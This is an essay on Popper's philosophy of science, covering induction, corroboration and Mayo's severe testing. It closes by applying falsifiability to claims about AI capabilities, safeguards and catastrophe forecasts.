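Goodman did think of the grue hypothesis, but Musgrave could respond with an idea he once tentatively favoured, that evidence supports a new theory only if the established theory doesn't predict it too. He uses it against philosophers who say that the world merely behaves *as if* an accepted theory were true. Their hypothesis came later and predicts nothing different, so no evidence supports it over the original. "All emeralds are grue" also came later, and it predicts nothing different about any emerald examined before 2030.

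This breaks the tie, but only because people happened to think of "green" first. Musgrave admits that his idea makes evidence depend on history. If Newton had never existed and Einstein had come straight after Aristotle, relativity would have much more support than it does, because some of the evidence now credited to Newton's theory would have counted for relativity instead. Historians of science can perhaps accept that, but the jeweller has less reason to, since the order in which people thought of the two hypotheses seems to have no bearing on the colour of the stones.

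Musgrave also has to explain why surviving criticism is the right sort of reason for believing. Pascal's wager, which he has cited as a precedent, gives people a reason to believe in God that isn't evidence for God's existence. But if a billionaire offered someone a fortune to believe that a lift was safe, she would have a reason of that sort too, and it wouldn't help her decide whether to get in. Musgrave wants a reason to think the theory *true*, so he needs the principle that it is reasonable to believe whatever has best withstood serious criticism. (Mayo objects that a theory can be the best tested so far without anyone having tested it well.)

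*Is it true that all epistemic principles can only be defended circularly? (2014)* quotes Musgrave considering the objection that critical rationalists can defend his principle only by its own standard. He grants the point but replies that the same is true of every principle about what to believe. If he is right, Popperians cannot reject the defence of induction by its past success just because it is circular. They would need some other reason to prefer Musgrave's principle to a principle of induction.

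### Using theories to rule out actions

David Miller, Popper's co-author in the attack on inductive probability, thinks rational people don't need reasons at all. Miller (2007), in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, says that we propose an action first and then use our theories to eliminate it if they imply that it will fail, rather than acting *on* the theories. We may take an action that survives because nobody has found anything wrong with it, even though surviving gives it no support.

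Forrester (2020) replies to Salmon in *Salmon on rational prediction*, which is influenced by the physicist David Deutsch. He argues that an unrefuted theory implies that the person at the tenth-storey window may be hurt if she jumps but not if she takes the lift. The claim that she can jump safely contradicts this theory, so he counts it as refuted. On this account, she doesn't need to calculate how probable the theory is.

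But a rival theory could predict that gravity will stop at noon today. No observation has refuted this theory either, and it contradicts the claim that she will fall if she jumps at 12:01. If contradicting an unrefuted theory were enough for refutation, each claim would refute the other. So she has to accept one theory and reject the other before she can eliminate anything. Miller admits something similar in the abstract of his chapter *Induction: A Problem Solved*, where he says that the practical problem is easily solved if we allow that the agent accepts some universal generalisations as true, but Salmon's question was which ones to accept.

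Miller is unusually frank about the limits of his account. He asks why someone with a headache should take aspirin rather than an untested cure such as mackerel and marmalade macaroons. A critical rationalist wouldn't advise against the aspirin, but wouldn't advise against the macaroons either unless another theory ruled them out, as Miller suspects biochemistry does. He then supposes that both cures have been thoroughly tested, and that aspirin works 99 per cent of the time and the macaroons 2 per cent. In that case biochemistry can't rule out the macaroons, because they sometimes work, and today's headache may be one of the 2 per cent they cure.

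Miller's tentative solution is an analogy with insurance. Travellers can insure against losing a suitcase, and in principle could also insure against its safe arrival. Insuring against loss is much cheaper, because most suitcases arrive. A prudent traveller therefore buys the cheaper policy and plans as if the suitcase will arrive, since the insurer will compensate her if it doesn't. By analogy, she should plan as if the more frequent outcome will happen in other cases too. Miller admitted "grave doubts" about this argument and asked his audience to explain what was wrong with it. One problem is that the policy's low price depends on the insurer expecting future suitcases to go missing about as often as past ones did, so the traveller is still relying on the insurer's induction.

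In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, Miller (2014) returned to decision making as one of several problems that he thought critical rationalism had not yet answered as clearly as it had answered the problem of induction. Sepetyi thinks the difficulty is more fundamental, because being rational essentially involves weighing reasons for and against the options, and Miller allows only criticism. Miller can still advise us, without predicting success, to prefer actions whose bad effects we could undo. This is often wise, but judging that a mistake can be undone is also a prediction.

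### Explanations instead of records

Deutsch agrees that surviving tests gives no support to a theory's predictions, but denies that this leaves us with endlessly many theories to choose from. In a dialogue in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he considered a rival theory of gravity that predicts that someone who jumped off the Eiffel Tower would float. The rival keeps the accepted explanation of gravity and adds an exception that it doesn't explain. Deutsch thinks we can reject it for that reason, without testing it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he described a good explanation as one that is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to account for.

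Grue does badly by this standard. Emeralds look green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb green light less than most other colours. If the unopened seam contains blue emeralds, either their chemistry is different or chromium behaves differently in stones that nobody will reach before 2031. Nothing in physics connects the behaviour of chromium with the date a stone is dug up.

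Deutsch's criticism is better than the complaint that the definition of "grue" contains a date, which Goodman answered. A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it by the end of 2030 and it is blue, or if no one does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined by the end of 2030, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would contain the date. But whatever words they used, they would still have to explain why chromium behaves differently in the unopened seam.

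This reply comes closer to how scientists think than any appeal to records, since nobody rejects grue by counting emeralds. But Salmon could repeat his question and ask why an unexplained exception, which makes a theory a worse explanation, should also make its next prediction less likely to come true. To conclude that it does, we need to assume that the world doesn't contain many exceptions of that kind. Deutsch would call this demand for justification a mistake, and say that we have a criticism of the rival and none of the accepted theory. But that criticism concerns how well the rival explains things, not what colour the jeweller's stones will be.

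Worse explanations sometimes predict better. In 1900 an astronomer could have kept Newton's theory and added, without explanation, that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds per century. This would have been a poor theory by Deutsch's standard, but it would have predicted Mercury's position better than Newton's theory did. Deutsch could fairly reply that astronomers needed this exception to fit their observations, whereas no observation suggests that chromium is about to behave differently. But then past observations do count when people choose which exceptions to expect.

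### Closeness to the truth

Salmon suspected that Popper trusted well-tested theories because he was a realist. Popper had written that anyone who believes in an external world must also believe that it contains regularities, and Salmon thought this might be the old principle that nature is uniform. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper (2010)*, a post on a critical rationalist website, replies that Popper held realism as a conjecture, to be kept as long as it withstood criticism, and didn't infer it from observations. That is a fair defence of Popper's consistency, but believing in regularities wouldn't give him a reason to rely on well-tested theories, because a world in which all emeralds are grue also contains a regularity.

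A more promising suggestion is that successful theories are at least partly true. Putnam (1976) argued that this is the natural explanation of their success. If there were no electrons or DNA molecules, it would be hard to explain why theories about them make correct predictions. Popper similarly wrote in 1974 that it would be a very improbable coincidence for Einstein's theory to correctly predict precise measurements that earlier theories hadn't if there were no truth in it. He even allowed that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in this.

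The philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's most influential reviser, had pressed him to admit this. In *Popper on Demarcation and Induction* (1974), Lakatos compared Popper's method to chess, whose rules determine which moves are proper but don't explain why anyone should play. When a hypothesis passes a test, scientists declare it corroborated, which only means that it invites further challenges. Lakatos found nothing in Popper's work to show that one set of rules leads towards the truth more successfully than another. He urged Popper to add, as an unproved conjecture, the inductive principle that a theory's corroboration is a sign of its closeness to the truth.

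Popper had tried to define closeness to the truth in the 1960s. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies, A implies no falsehood that B doesn't, and A does better on at least one count. In 1974 Miller and the Czech philosopher Pavel Tichý independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another theory in this sense.

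The proof is short. Suppose A is false, and let *f* be a falsehood that it implies.

- If A implies a truth *t* that B doesn't, then A also implies "*t* and *f*", which is false and which B doesn't imply.
- If B implies a falsehood *g* that A doesn't, then B also implies "*g* or not-*f*", which is true because *f* is false. A can't imply it, because together with *f* it would give *g*.

So A can't do better than B on one count without doing worse on the other. If general relativity turns out to be false in some detail, then by this definition it is no closer to the truth than the theory that gravity has no effect on light. Philosophers have since proposed other definitions but haven't agreed on one.

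A better definition of closeness to the truth would not be enough for the jeweller. Newton's theory is presumably close to the truth on any sensible definition, but it was wrong about Mercury and about starlight near the Sun. To rely on a particular prediction, we need a more specific claim, for instance that well-tested theories are usually right about cases similar to those they have been tested on. We also need to know which cases count as similar, since "green" and "grue" sort emeralds differently. Lakatos's principle can't settle this because the green and grue hypotheses are equally corroborated. We would have to add something like Deutsch's objection to unexplained exceptions.

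### What a Popperian has to give up

The dispute comes down to four claims, each of which many Popperians would like to keep or would find hard to deny:

- A theory's record gives no reason to expect its next prediction to come true.
- If the stakes are equal, it is more rational to act on the best-tested theory's prediction than on a contrary prediction from an untested theory.
- If the stakes are equal, it is more rational to act on one prediction than on a contrary one only if there is more reason to expect it to come true.
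- If there is more reason to expect the best-tested theory's prediction to come true, that reason comes from the theory's record.

These claims can't all be true. If it is more rational to act on the best-tested theory, there must be more reason to expect its prediction to come true. That reason must come from the theory's record of surviving tests, which supposedly gives none. Popper insisted on the first two claims and never said clearly which of the others he rejected.

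Frederick denies that it is more rational to act on the best-tested theory, so he has no advice for the person at the window. Miller denies that rational action requires a reason to expect success, but he couldn't explain why people should take aspirin. Deutsch says the reason need not come from the theory's record, but he has to assume that the world is mostly free of unexplained exceptions. Musgrave and Lakatos accept that a good record is a reason to expect more success. To support this, Musgrave needs a principle about reasonable belief that he can defend only with a circular argument, and Lakatos needs a conjecture about the world that testing cannot establish.

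The assumption that Lakatos proposed, with Deutsch's restriction on arbitrary rivals, seems to require a Popperian to give up less than the other options do. A Popperian who accepts it can still hold that no observation proves a theory or gives it a definite probability, and that refutation needs only deduction once scientists have accepted an observation report. But the Popperian has to give up the claim to have done without induction, at least wherever somebody acts on a prediction, because that person would be using past tests to decide what to expect. Calling the assumption a conjecture is honest, and not very different from what a Bayesian does in choosing an initial probability. A Popperian who refuses to make any such assumption can report that the lift has passed every inspection, but can't say that this makes it a safer way down than the window.

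## Can severity be defined so that passing a test counts as evidence?

A lift's record of passing inspections is reassuring only if the inspections would probably have exposed a serious fault. If the inspectors checked only the buttons, the lift may still be dangerous. Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence on this idea, which she thinks Popper was trying to state but could not. She wants passing a severe test to be a reason for accepting a claim, without giving the claim a probability.

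### The best-tested theory may be badly tested

As Mayo reads Popper, a theory is the best tested if it fits a result that its existing rivals don't predict. General relativity met this condition in 1919, because the Newtonian calculation gave only half the deflection of starlight that general relativity predicted. But this condition compares the theory only with rivals that somebody has proposed, not with the catchall, which is the collection of all alternatives to a hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of.

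A theory can therefore be the best tested because it has few or no rivals, like the first explanation offered for a new disease. Popper also asked for sincere attempts at refutation and for results that were improbable given background knowledge. These demands exclude the weakest tests, but we can't use them to work out how often a false theory would pass.

Mayo thinks Popper couldn't supply this information because he would have had to call a test reliable. A reliable test would usually expose a false theory, including in cases where nobody has tried it yet, and Popper had given up justifying claims of that kind. In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, Mayo (2018) recalls that Popper once wrote to her that he regretted not studying statistics, and says she regretted it more than he did.

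### The dispute with Musgrave

In 2006 Mayo applied this criticism to Alan Musgrave's rule that it is reasonable to believe whatever has best withstood serious criticism. If a barely tested theory can satisfy it, people who follow the rule may often believe false theories. Musgrave had written that critical rationalists don't claim their method is reliable. Mayo replied that not promising reliability is different from saying it doesn't matter when a method is shown to be unreliable.

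Musgrave had also argued that nobody can defend a general principle about what to believe without going in a circle or starting a regress. Mayo thinks he confused principles that apply to themselves with principles that have no other support. She imagines a handbook of all the books in print, whose first page advises readers to trust it about which books are in print. The advice applies to itself, but readers can also find out how carefully the compilers check with publishers. They would have good reason to ignore the same advice in a sloppy handbook. Musgrave himself called the rule of believing anything said in a paper by Alan Musgrave "crazy", although it meets its own standard once he has printed it in a paper. Mayo infers that he must have some way of telling good rules from bad ones.

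Mayo shows that people can criticise a method without using it, which is enough for choosing between two handbooks. But Musgrave was discussing principles that cover every belief, including beliefs about how careful a handbook's compilers are. Anyone who checks the handbook relies on other methods, and a sceptic can question those too, so Mayo's argument doesn't end the regress.

### Mayo's definition

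On Mayo's definition, a claim passes a severe test if two conditions hold:

- The data fit the claim.
- If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that fit it less well.

Popper's severity formula uses the probability of a result given background knowledge, whereas the second condition concerns how the test would turn out if the claim were false. "False" here means that the claim is wrong in a specific way, for instance that an average is lower than claimed, not that something in the catchall is true. Statisticians can therefore calculate the probability in simple cases.

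Suppose a health department wants to know the mean height of twelve-year-olds in a city. Individual heights have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 10 cm. The department measures 100 children picked at random and gets a mean of 152 cm. The means of such samples have a standard deviation of only 10/√100, or 1 cm.

The claim that the true average is above 151 cm is false if the true average is 151 cm or less. If it were exactly 151 cm, the observed mean would be one standard deviation above it, and a sample would have a 0.84 probability of giving a lower mean than the one observed. If the true average were lower still, this probability would be higher. The claim therefore passes with a severity of 0.84.

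For the claim that the true average is above 153 cm, we do the same calculation with 153. If the true average were exactly 153 cm, a sample would give a mean below the observed 152 cm with a probability of only 0.16. The data are poor evidence for the claim, because a mean at least as high as the one observed would turn up 84 per cent of the time even though the claim was false.

| Claim about the true average | Severity |
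|---|---|
| Above 150 cm | 0.98 |
| Above 151 cm | 0.84 |
| Above 152 cm | 0.50 |
| Above 153 cm | 0.16 |

The same measurements are good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another, so Mayo calls a test severe only with respect to a specific claim. Sample size matters too, because a large sample can detect a small difference without being evidence of a large one. If the department had measured 10,000 children and found a mean of 150.2 cm, "above 150 cm" would again have a severity of 0.98, but "above 151 cm" would have a severity of practically zero.

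*Error and Inference* (2011), an essay by the statistician Christian Robert, objects that the definition assumes an unrealistic gap between a claim and its denial. No sample of 100 children could distinguish a true average of 150.99 cm from one of 151.01 cm. But severity depends on the distance between the observed mean and the limit named in the claim, not on such a gap. When the mean equals the limit, as with "above 152 cm", the severity is only 0.50.

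The severities in the table equal the probabilities a Bayesian would give the claims after treating all averages as equally likely beforehand, but they are not probabilities of the claims. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, notes that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recognised this kind of agreement. Severity and probability differ when the starting probabilities are unequal.

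Mayo's definition also accounts for results a tester leaves out. The soothsayer who publicised one success out of twenty had a 0.64 chance of getting at least one by luck, so the claim that she has a gift passes with a severity of only about 0.36.

Hypotheses built to fit the data get similar treatment. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and then proposes that it was bound to land in that exact sequence. This hypothesis makes the result certain, while a fair coin would produce it with a probability of 1/1,024, so Popper's formula gives the hypothesis a score of about 0.998. Mayo gives it no credit, because someone could have made up a hypothesis to fit whatever the coin did. Popper could reject the hypothesis as ad hoc, but he would need a separate rule to do so.

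### When a test finds nothing

When a drug trial finds no effect, Mayo's definition can help us tell whether the drug doesn't work or the trial was too small.

Suppose the health department knows that the average height used to be 150 cm, and will announce a rise only if the new sample has a mean of at least 152 cm. The mean turns out to be 151.5 cm, so the department announces nothing. The lack of an announcement is poor evidence that the rise was less than 1 cm, because even if the true average were now 151 cm, the sample mean would reach 152 cm only 16 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this chance of detecting an effect the power of the test. Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern statistical testing, complained in 1955 that scientists often took a failure to detect an effect as confirming that there was none. He advised them to look at the test's power first.

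Mayo also takes the actual result into account, in an example that uses the same numbers but starts from zero. A sample mean of 150.1 cm would also lead to no announcement, and the power is 0.16 for either result. But the severity of the claim that the average is below 151 cm is about 0.82 with a sample mean of 150.1 cm and only about 0.31 with one of 151.5 cm. Either result is strong evidence that the average is below 154 cm. A report that a test found nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless it also states how large an effect the test would have found.

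### Meehl's demand for riskier predictions

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who admired Popper, thought that his colleagues tested their theories too gently. They predicted only that one group would score higher than another, rejected the null hypothesis of no difference, and counted this in the theory's favour. In 1978 he called the practice "basically unsound". Two groups hardly ever have exactly the same average, so a large enough sample will nearly always show a difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly. After reading Meehl, Lakatos wondered whether statistical techniques in the social sciences mainly produced "phoney corroborations".

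Meehl wanted theories to predict particular numbers. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, an online introduction by Ladislas Nalborczyk, retells his example of a weather theory. Nobody will be impressed if the theory correctly predicts that it will rain sometime in April. People will be more impressed if it correctly names the five days on which rain falls, and will take it very seriously if it also predicts how many millimetres fall on each.

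He also proposed an index of corroboration, which multiplies a prediction's accuracy by its precision. Accuracy is 1 minus the prediction's error as a share of the range of plausible values, and precision is 1 minus the width of the predicted interval as a share of the same range. Suppose plausible IQ scores run from 55 to 145, a range of 90 points. A successful prediction of 111 to 114 scores 1 − 3/90, or about 0.97, but a successful one of "above 100" scores only 0.5. If the measured value is 120, the precise prediction misses by 6 points and still scores about 0.90.

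Meehl wanted near misses to count in a theory's favor, because a bold theory that is nearly right may be worth improving. But his case for precise predictions is much better than his index, which is too lenient. If the measured value were 145, the precise prediction would miss by 31 points and still score about 0.63, more than the vague prediction that was correct. Popper would have called the precise theory refuted.

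Mayo agrees that the practice he attacked was bad, but blames the jump from finding a statistical difference to accepting an explanation of it. Some psychologists asked people to unscramble words to do with soap, and reported that these people then judged immoral acts less harshly. A reliable difference between them and a control group wouldn't by itself show that feelings of cleanliness had caused it. For the explanation to pass a severe test, the experiment would have to be unlikely to find a difference if the explanation were false. Well-run controlled trials of fertiliser come close to this, because a useless fertiliser won't regularly produce bigger harvests in them. A prediction that gives only the direction of an effect can therefore be risky enough if the experiment excludes other causes.

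### Base rates

Bayesians such as Colin Howson have objected that a claim can pass a severe test and still be very improbable. Mayo discusses this objection using the example of Isaac, a student who takes an exam to find out whether he is ready for college. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of ready students pass and 10 per cent of unready students do. If Isaac passes, the claim that he is ready has a severity of 0.9. But if he was picked at random from a town where only one student in a hundred is ready, the probability that he is ready is only about 0.08.

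Mayo replies that being highly probable differs from being well tested. In her version of the example, Isaac comes from a wealthy suburb where 95 per cent of students are ready. Even if he fails the exam, the probability that he is ready is still about 0.68. She asks how often an unready student would get such a favourable verdict. With these numbers, an unready student from the suburb always would, because every student there is judged probably ready whether they pass or fail. That is a strong reason not to attribute the high probability to the exam. She also denies that the proportion of ready students in a group is the probability that a particular student is ready.

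This last point is hard to accept for someone making the decisions. If a college admitted everyone from the poorer town who passed, about 92 per cent of them would be unready. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) similarly argues that passing a test justifies accepting a hypothesis only if the test is strong enough for the hypothesis's initial probability. To make readiness 90 per cent probable for a student from the town, ready students would have to be about 890 times as likely to pass as unready ones, rather than nine times as likely, as they are on this test.

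Severity is a good measure of what the exam has contributed, and a Bayesian can agree that Isaac's pass is evidence in his favour. But severity doesn't determine how confident the college should be in him. Mayo allows that people may want well-tested claims in some contexts and probable ones in others, but anyone who has to act on a claim will usually need to know both how well tested and how probable it is.

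### Large theories and single events

All of these calculations depend on a simple statistical model. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing" (2019)*, Robert compares Mayo's examples to "testing in Flatland" because they have only one or two unknown quantities. He says he has no idea how to apply severity to more complex models. It is even less clear how to calculate the chance that general relativity would have passed its tests if it were false.

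Mayo applies severity to the specific claims that a theory makes about particular effects, not to the whole theory. The eclipse observations can severely test the claim that starlight near the Sun bends by a certain amount, but not everything else that general relativity implies. Alan Chalmers and Larry Laudan suggested that she call a theory severely tested if it has survived tests that its known rivals failed. She refused, because this would bring back the problem that a theory can be better tested than its rivals without having been tested well.

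Her approach has the advantage that its results last. A theory that is merely the best tested so far can lose that status when a new rival appears, but a well-tested measurement of the bending of light stands whichever theory of gravity is right. Physicists can also invent rivals that agree with general relativity on everything measured so far, to find out which parts of the theory they haven't yet tested. The disadvantage is that they can't call the whole theory severely tested while important parts of it remain untested.

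Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues object that a theory should then become less credible as it collects more successes. If a theory consists of ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.60. In his paper on preregistration, Rubin points out that the objection assumes a different conception of severity from Mayo's. Suppose each claim has passed a test that had a 0.95 probability of catching it if it were false. If the theory is false, at least one claim is false, so the chance that all ten would pass is at most 0.05. This is a good reply for a theory that consists of ten tested claims, but a universal law also covers cases that nobody has tested.

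Single events cause a different problem, because there are no repetitions in which to count errors. Mayo says severity doesn't always need a number. She quotes the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, who calls a test severe if it could lead to a false conclusion "only under extraordinary circumstances".

Researchers studying the brain disease kuru, for example, could recognize a hard test without calculating a probability. Biologists used to believe that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. The agents that cause kuru and related diseases, now called prions, survived ultraviolet light, boiling and hospital disinfectants. If they had contained nucleic acid, at least one of these treatments should have destroyed them. The researchers could judge this because they knew from experience what the treatments did to viruses and bacteria. People have much less experience to draw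 on when they face an unprecedented event, and they may call the circumstances extraordinary only because they haven't thought of the ordinary ones.

### Is trusting a test's error rate just induction?

For Mayo, the test actually used must have been capable of exposing the error in question. A good error rate in the long run is not enough, because a method's reliability doesn't simply "rub off", as she puts it, on each conclusion. She uses an example from the statistician David Cox, in which a researcher tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. The procedure is right 75 per cent of the time, but if the researcher knows she used the bad scale, she can't claim 75 per cent accuracy for her measurement.

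However, to know what a scale would have shown, we have to assume that it worked today as it did when somebody last checked it against known weights, so a critic can say that Mayo has brought back induction. Mayo accepts the word but defines induction as severe testing. She rejects only the crude rule that what has happened so far will go on happening, which sensible people don't follow anyway. Musgrave had observed, for example, that nobody expects a joke to get funnier each time the same person hears it.

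Mayo also argues that scientists can test the assumptions behind their error rates. For example, they can deliberately bias a sample and see whether their checks detect it. In the 1980s Salmon told her that philosophers had thought nobody could justify a statistical model without arguing in a circle. She believes she later convinced him that they had given up too soon.

A sceptic can still say that something else explains the results, and that every instrument behaves as if the claim were true. Mayo answers that this reply can be made against any claim, so anyone who relies on it could never discover that a claim is true. This gives scientists a good reason to ignore the sceptic, but it doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong, because a method that lets us learn in a regular world may fail if the world isn't regular. Salmon's question about what a record of past success implies therefore applies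 to instruments as well as theories. But Mayo has turned much of that question into smaller ones that scientists can investigate, such as whether a scale has drifted.

### Is this still corroboration?

Mayo calls a claim "corroborated" when it has passed a severe test. But for Popper, corroboration was only a report of a theory's past tests. Mayo's severity includes a judgement about how the test would have turned out if the claim had been false, and she treats a pass as a reason to accept the claim.

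Rubin argues that Mayo's account doesn't fit Popper's philosophy, because Popper's is about testing theories against rival theories and Mayo's is mostly about experimental methods and local claims. He quotes her 1996 statement that it "does not find its home in a Popperian framework". He seems to be right, since Mayo can explain why passing a test is evidence only by relying on the reliability of methods, which Popper refused to do. A Popperian who accepts her definition of severity gets a more useful notion of a severe test but has to admit that it depends on induction.

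## Which claims about AI can be refuted at all?

A test can expose an error in a claim only if some possible result would contradict it. Many claims about AI, as usually stated, don't meet this condition, and better experiments won't help. The table sorts some common claims by their logical form.

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This system can do X | One success | No finite number of failures |
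| No user can get this system to do X | No finite number of failures | One success |
| Every safeguard has some weakness | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI will some day cause a catastrophe | A catastrophe | Nothing |
| AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2040 | A catastrophe by then | Reaching 2041 without one |
| The chance of a catastrophe by then is 10 per cent | Nothing | No single outcome |

### What a system can and can't do

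The claim "This system can find a security flaw in that bank's software" means that at least one attempt would succeed. A hundred failures don't refute it, because the next attempt might succeed with better instructions or more computing time. Someone who believes the claim can always say that the testers didn't do enough elicitation, the researchers' term for trying to bring out the most a system can do.

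"No user can get this system to explain how to make nerve gas" has the same form as "All swans are white". One user who gets the explanation refutes it, but testers can't try every possible wording. If they try hard to get the explanation and fail, they have corroborated the claim in Popper's sense.

Adding limits can make it possible to refute a claim about what a system can do. "The system will find the flaw within 100 attempts, using these tools" is false if all 100 fail. But the system might still find the flaw with more attempts or other tools, so the developer can't conclude that it is unable to.

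The claim that every safeguard has a weakness can be neither refuted nor established. To refute it, someone would have to show that one safeguard has no weakness, and to establish it, someone would have to find a weakness in every safeguard, including those nobody has built yet.

### Adding a date

The claim that AI will some day cause a catastrophe can't be refuted, because every year without one is consistent with it. Adding a deadline makes it refutable, but anyone who has to decide before the deadline whether to build a system can't wait for the result, and if the claim is true, they would find out through the catastrophe.

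It is also easy to make a refutable claim. "AI will kill everyone by midnight tonight" is clearly refutable, but nobody should take it seriously. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, makes this point with nineteenth-century maps of a flat Earth. These maps put the southern tips of Africa and South America much further apart than they are on a globe, and sailors could check the distance.

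Forecasters can also replace a date that has passed with a later one. A hostile newsletter article, *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, complains that people who predict disaster "just move the timeline" and insist they were right. If someone says flatly that an event will happen by 2027 and it doesn't, the claim is false, and a new claim about 2030 starts with no track record. But many forecasters spread their probabilities over a range of years, and one uneventful year doesn't contradict such a forecast.

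### Why a claim and its denial can differ

"No AI system will ever cause a catastrophe" can be refuted, but its denial, "Some AI system will some day cause a catastrophe", can't. Carl Hempel pointed out the general problem that a claim can be falsifiable even when its denial isn't. In Norton's example, physicists could falsify "All electrons are spin one half" by finding an electron with a different spin, but to falsify "There exists an electron that is not spin one half" they would have to check every electron, which nobody can do.

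By Popper's criterion, the sweeping reassurance is a scientific claim and the sweeping warning isn't, but this doesn't make the reassurance more likely to be true.

Optimists also make irrefutable claims. A refutable statement can imply an irrefutable one, as Norton shows with Vulcan, the planet Le Verrier proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. Astronomers could refute the claim that Vulcan explained the orbit. But that claim implies that Newton's theory can explain the orbit *somehow*, and no number of failed attempts refutes this. In the same way, the refutable claim "This training method will keep AI systems honest" implies the irrefutable claim "Some training method will keep them honest."

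Norton takes such cases as a reason not to define science by falsifiability. Popper's answer was that a bare claim that something exists isn't testable alone but can be part of a testable theory. In 1920, for instance, nobody could have refuted the statement that an element with atomic number 72 exists. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom then implied that this element would resemble zirconium. Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy looked for it in zirconium ores and announced in 1923 that they had found it, naming it hafnium. A thorough search of those ores that found nothing would have counted against Bohr's theory. People who expect AI to be dangerous can make their claim testable in the same way, by proposing a theory that predicts where the danger can be observed.

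### A chance of 10 per cent

If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10 per cent, their estimate is consistent with both a catastrophe and its absence. Popper faced the same difficulty with coins and gases, because even a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row. Yet physicists reject probability statements when the results differ greatly from the stated probabilities.

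Popper therefore proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists should treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis ruled them out, provided that they can reproduce those results. Logic doesn't fix how improbable a result has to be, so scientists must choose a limit, preferably before they see the data.

Suppose a developer claims that a system refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests of a certain kind. Testers try 1,000 such requests, picked at random. They should expect about 10 to get through, but 30 do. If the developer's figure were right, 30 or more would get through only about once in five million such tests. If a second batch gives a similar result, Popper's rule lets the testers reject the figure.

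The rule doesn't help with a forecast of a single catastrophe, because there is nothing to repeat. An event with a 10 per cent chance is also not very improbable. Someone could check how often events happened when a forecaster gave them a 10 per cent chance, but this would test the forecaster's general judgement, not the figure for catastrophe.

### Prediction and prophecy

In the 1940s and 1950s, Popper attacked what he called historicism, especially Marxism, for holding that social science should discover where history is heading. He argued that historical prophecies are unconditional, while ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. For example, the water in a kettle will boil if someone heats it enough.

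Astronomers make unconditional predictions, such as the dates of eclipses. Popper thought they could do this because the solar system repeats its movements and almost nothing from outside disturbs them. Human societies aren't repetitive and isolated in this way, so the fact that astronomers can predict eclipses is no reason to expect that anyone can predict revolutions.

"AI systems will match human experts by 2035" is a prophecy in this sense. Whether it comes true depends on wars, investment and the decisions of a few companies and governments, as well as on technical facts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like today's methods, it will kill everyone. This claim has the form of a conditional prediction instead. It would be refuted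 if people survived a superhuman AI built with such methods, but nobody can test it directly without building one.

### Trends are not laws

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend. Popper warned that a trend, such as population growth, is a fact about a particular period, and that even a trend that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade. A law, by contrast, describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold. Forecasters who identify the conditions that sustain a trend can turn it into a conditional prediction, but they also have to ask whether those conditions will last.

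The best-known regularities in AI are scaling laws, which link a model's accuracy to the computing power that goes into it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, cite them as a reason to expect continued progress. They are closer to Popper's laws than a curve over time is, because they are conditional. To get a date from them, a forecaster also has to assume that companies will keep buying more computing power and that the link will hold beyond the range already tested. Even then, accuracy at predicting text isn't the same as the ability to do a particular job. Cappelen and colleagues also mention the worry that developers will run out of human-written data, in which case one of the conditions would no longer hold.

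A forecaster who lists these assumptions makes a better claim than one who only extends the trend line, because if progress slows, people can check which assumption failed. Popper would still deny that the past curve is a reason to expect the next point on it, and Salmon's objection applies to this forecast as much as to any other prediction.

### Can anyone predict the growth of knowledge?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper gave a shorter argument against prophecy. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and no one can predict that growth by scientific methods, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". So no one can predict the course of history by scientific methods. He also claimed that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, could predict its own future results.

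The argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, since anyone who could state next year's discovery now would already have made it. It is weaker about whether and when a discovery will come. In 1990 biologists planned to sequence the human genome within fifteen years, and in 2003 they announced that they had finished. They could predict this without knowing the sequence because they knew roughly how to find it and mainly needed faster machines and more money.

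So how strongly Popper's argument counts against AI timelines depends on what human-level AI still requires. If developers can reach it by doing more of what they already do, a forecast resembles the genome plan. If they need a fundamentally new design, as some sceptics quoted by Cappelen and colleagues think, nobody can work out when the idea will come or rule out that it will come next year. Popper's argument therefore gives no support to confident predictions that powerful AI is decades away.

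### Are arguments for catastrophe unfalsifiable?

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares often say that no evidence could count against their view. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, made a similar charge against arguments for AI catastrophe in general. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument as saying that these claims are unfalsifiable and that they contradict themselves by imagining an AI powerful enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a faulty rule blindly. The two charges are hard to reconcile, because logic alone refutes a theory that contradicts itself. I don't think the claims contradict themselves, since someone can be very good at getting what they want and still want something foolish.

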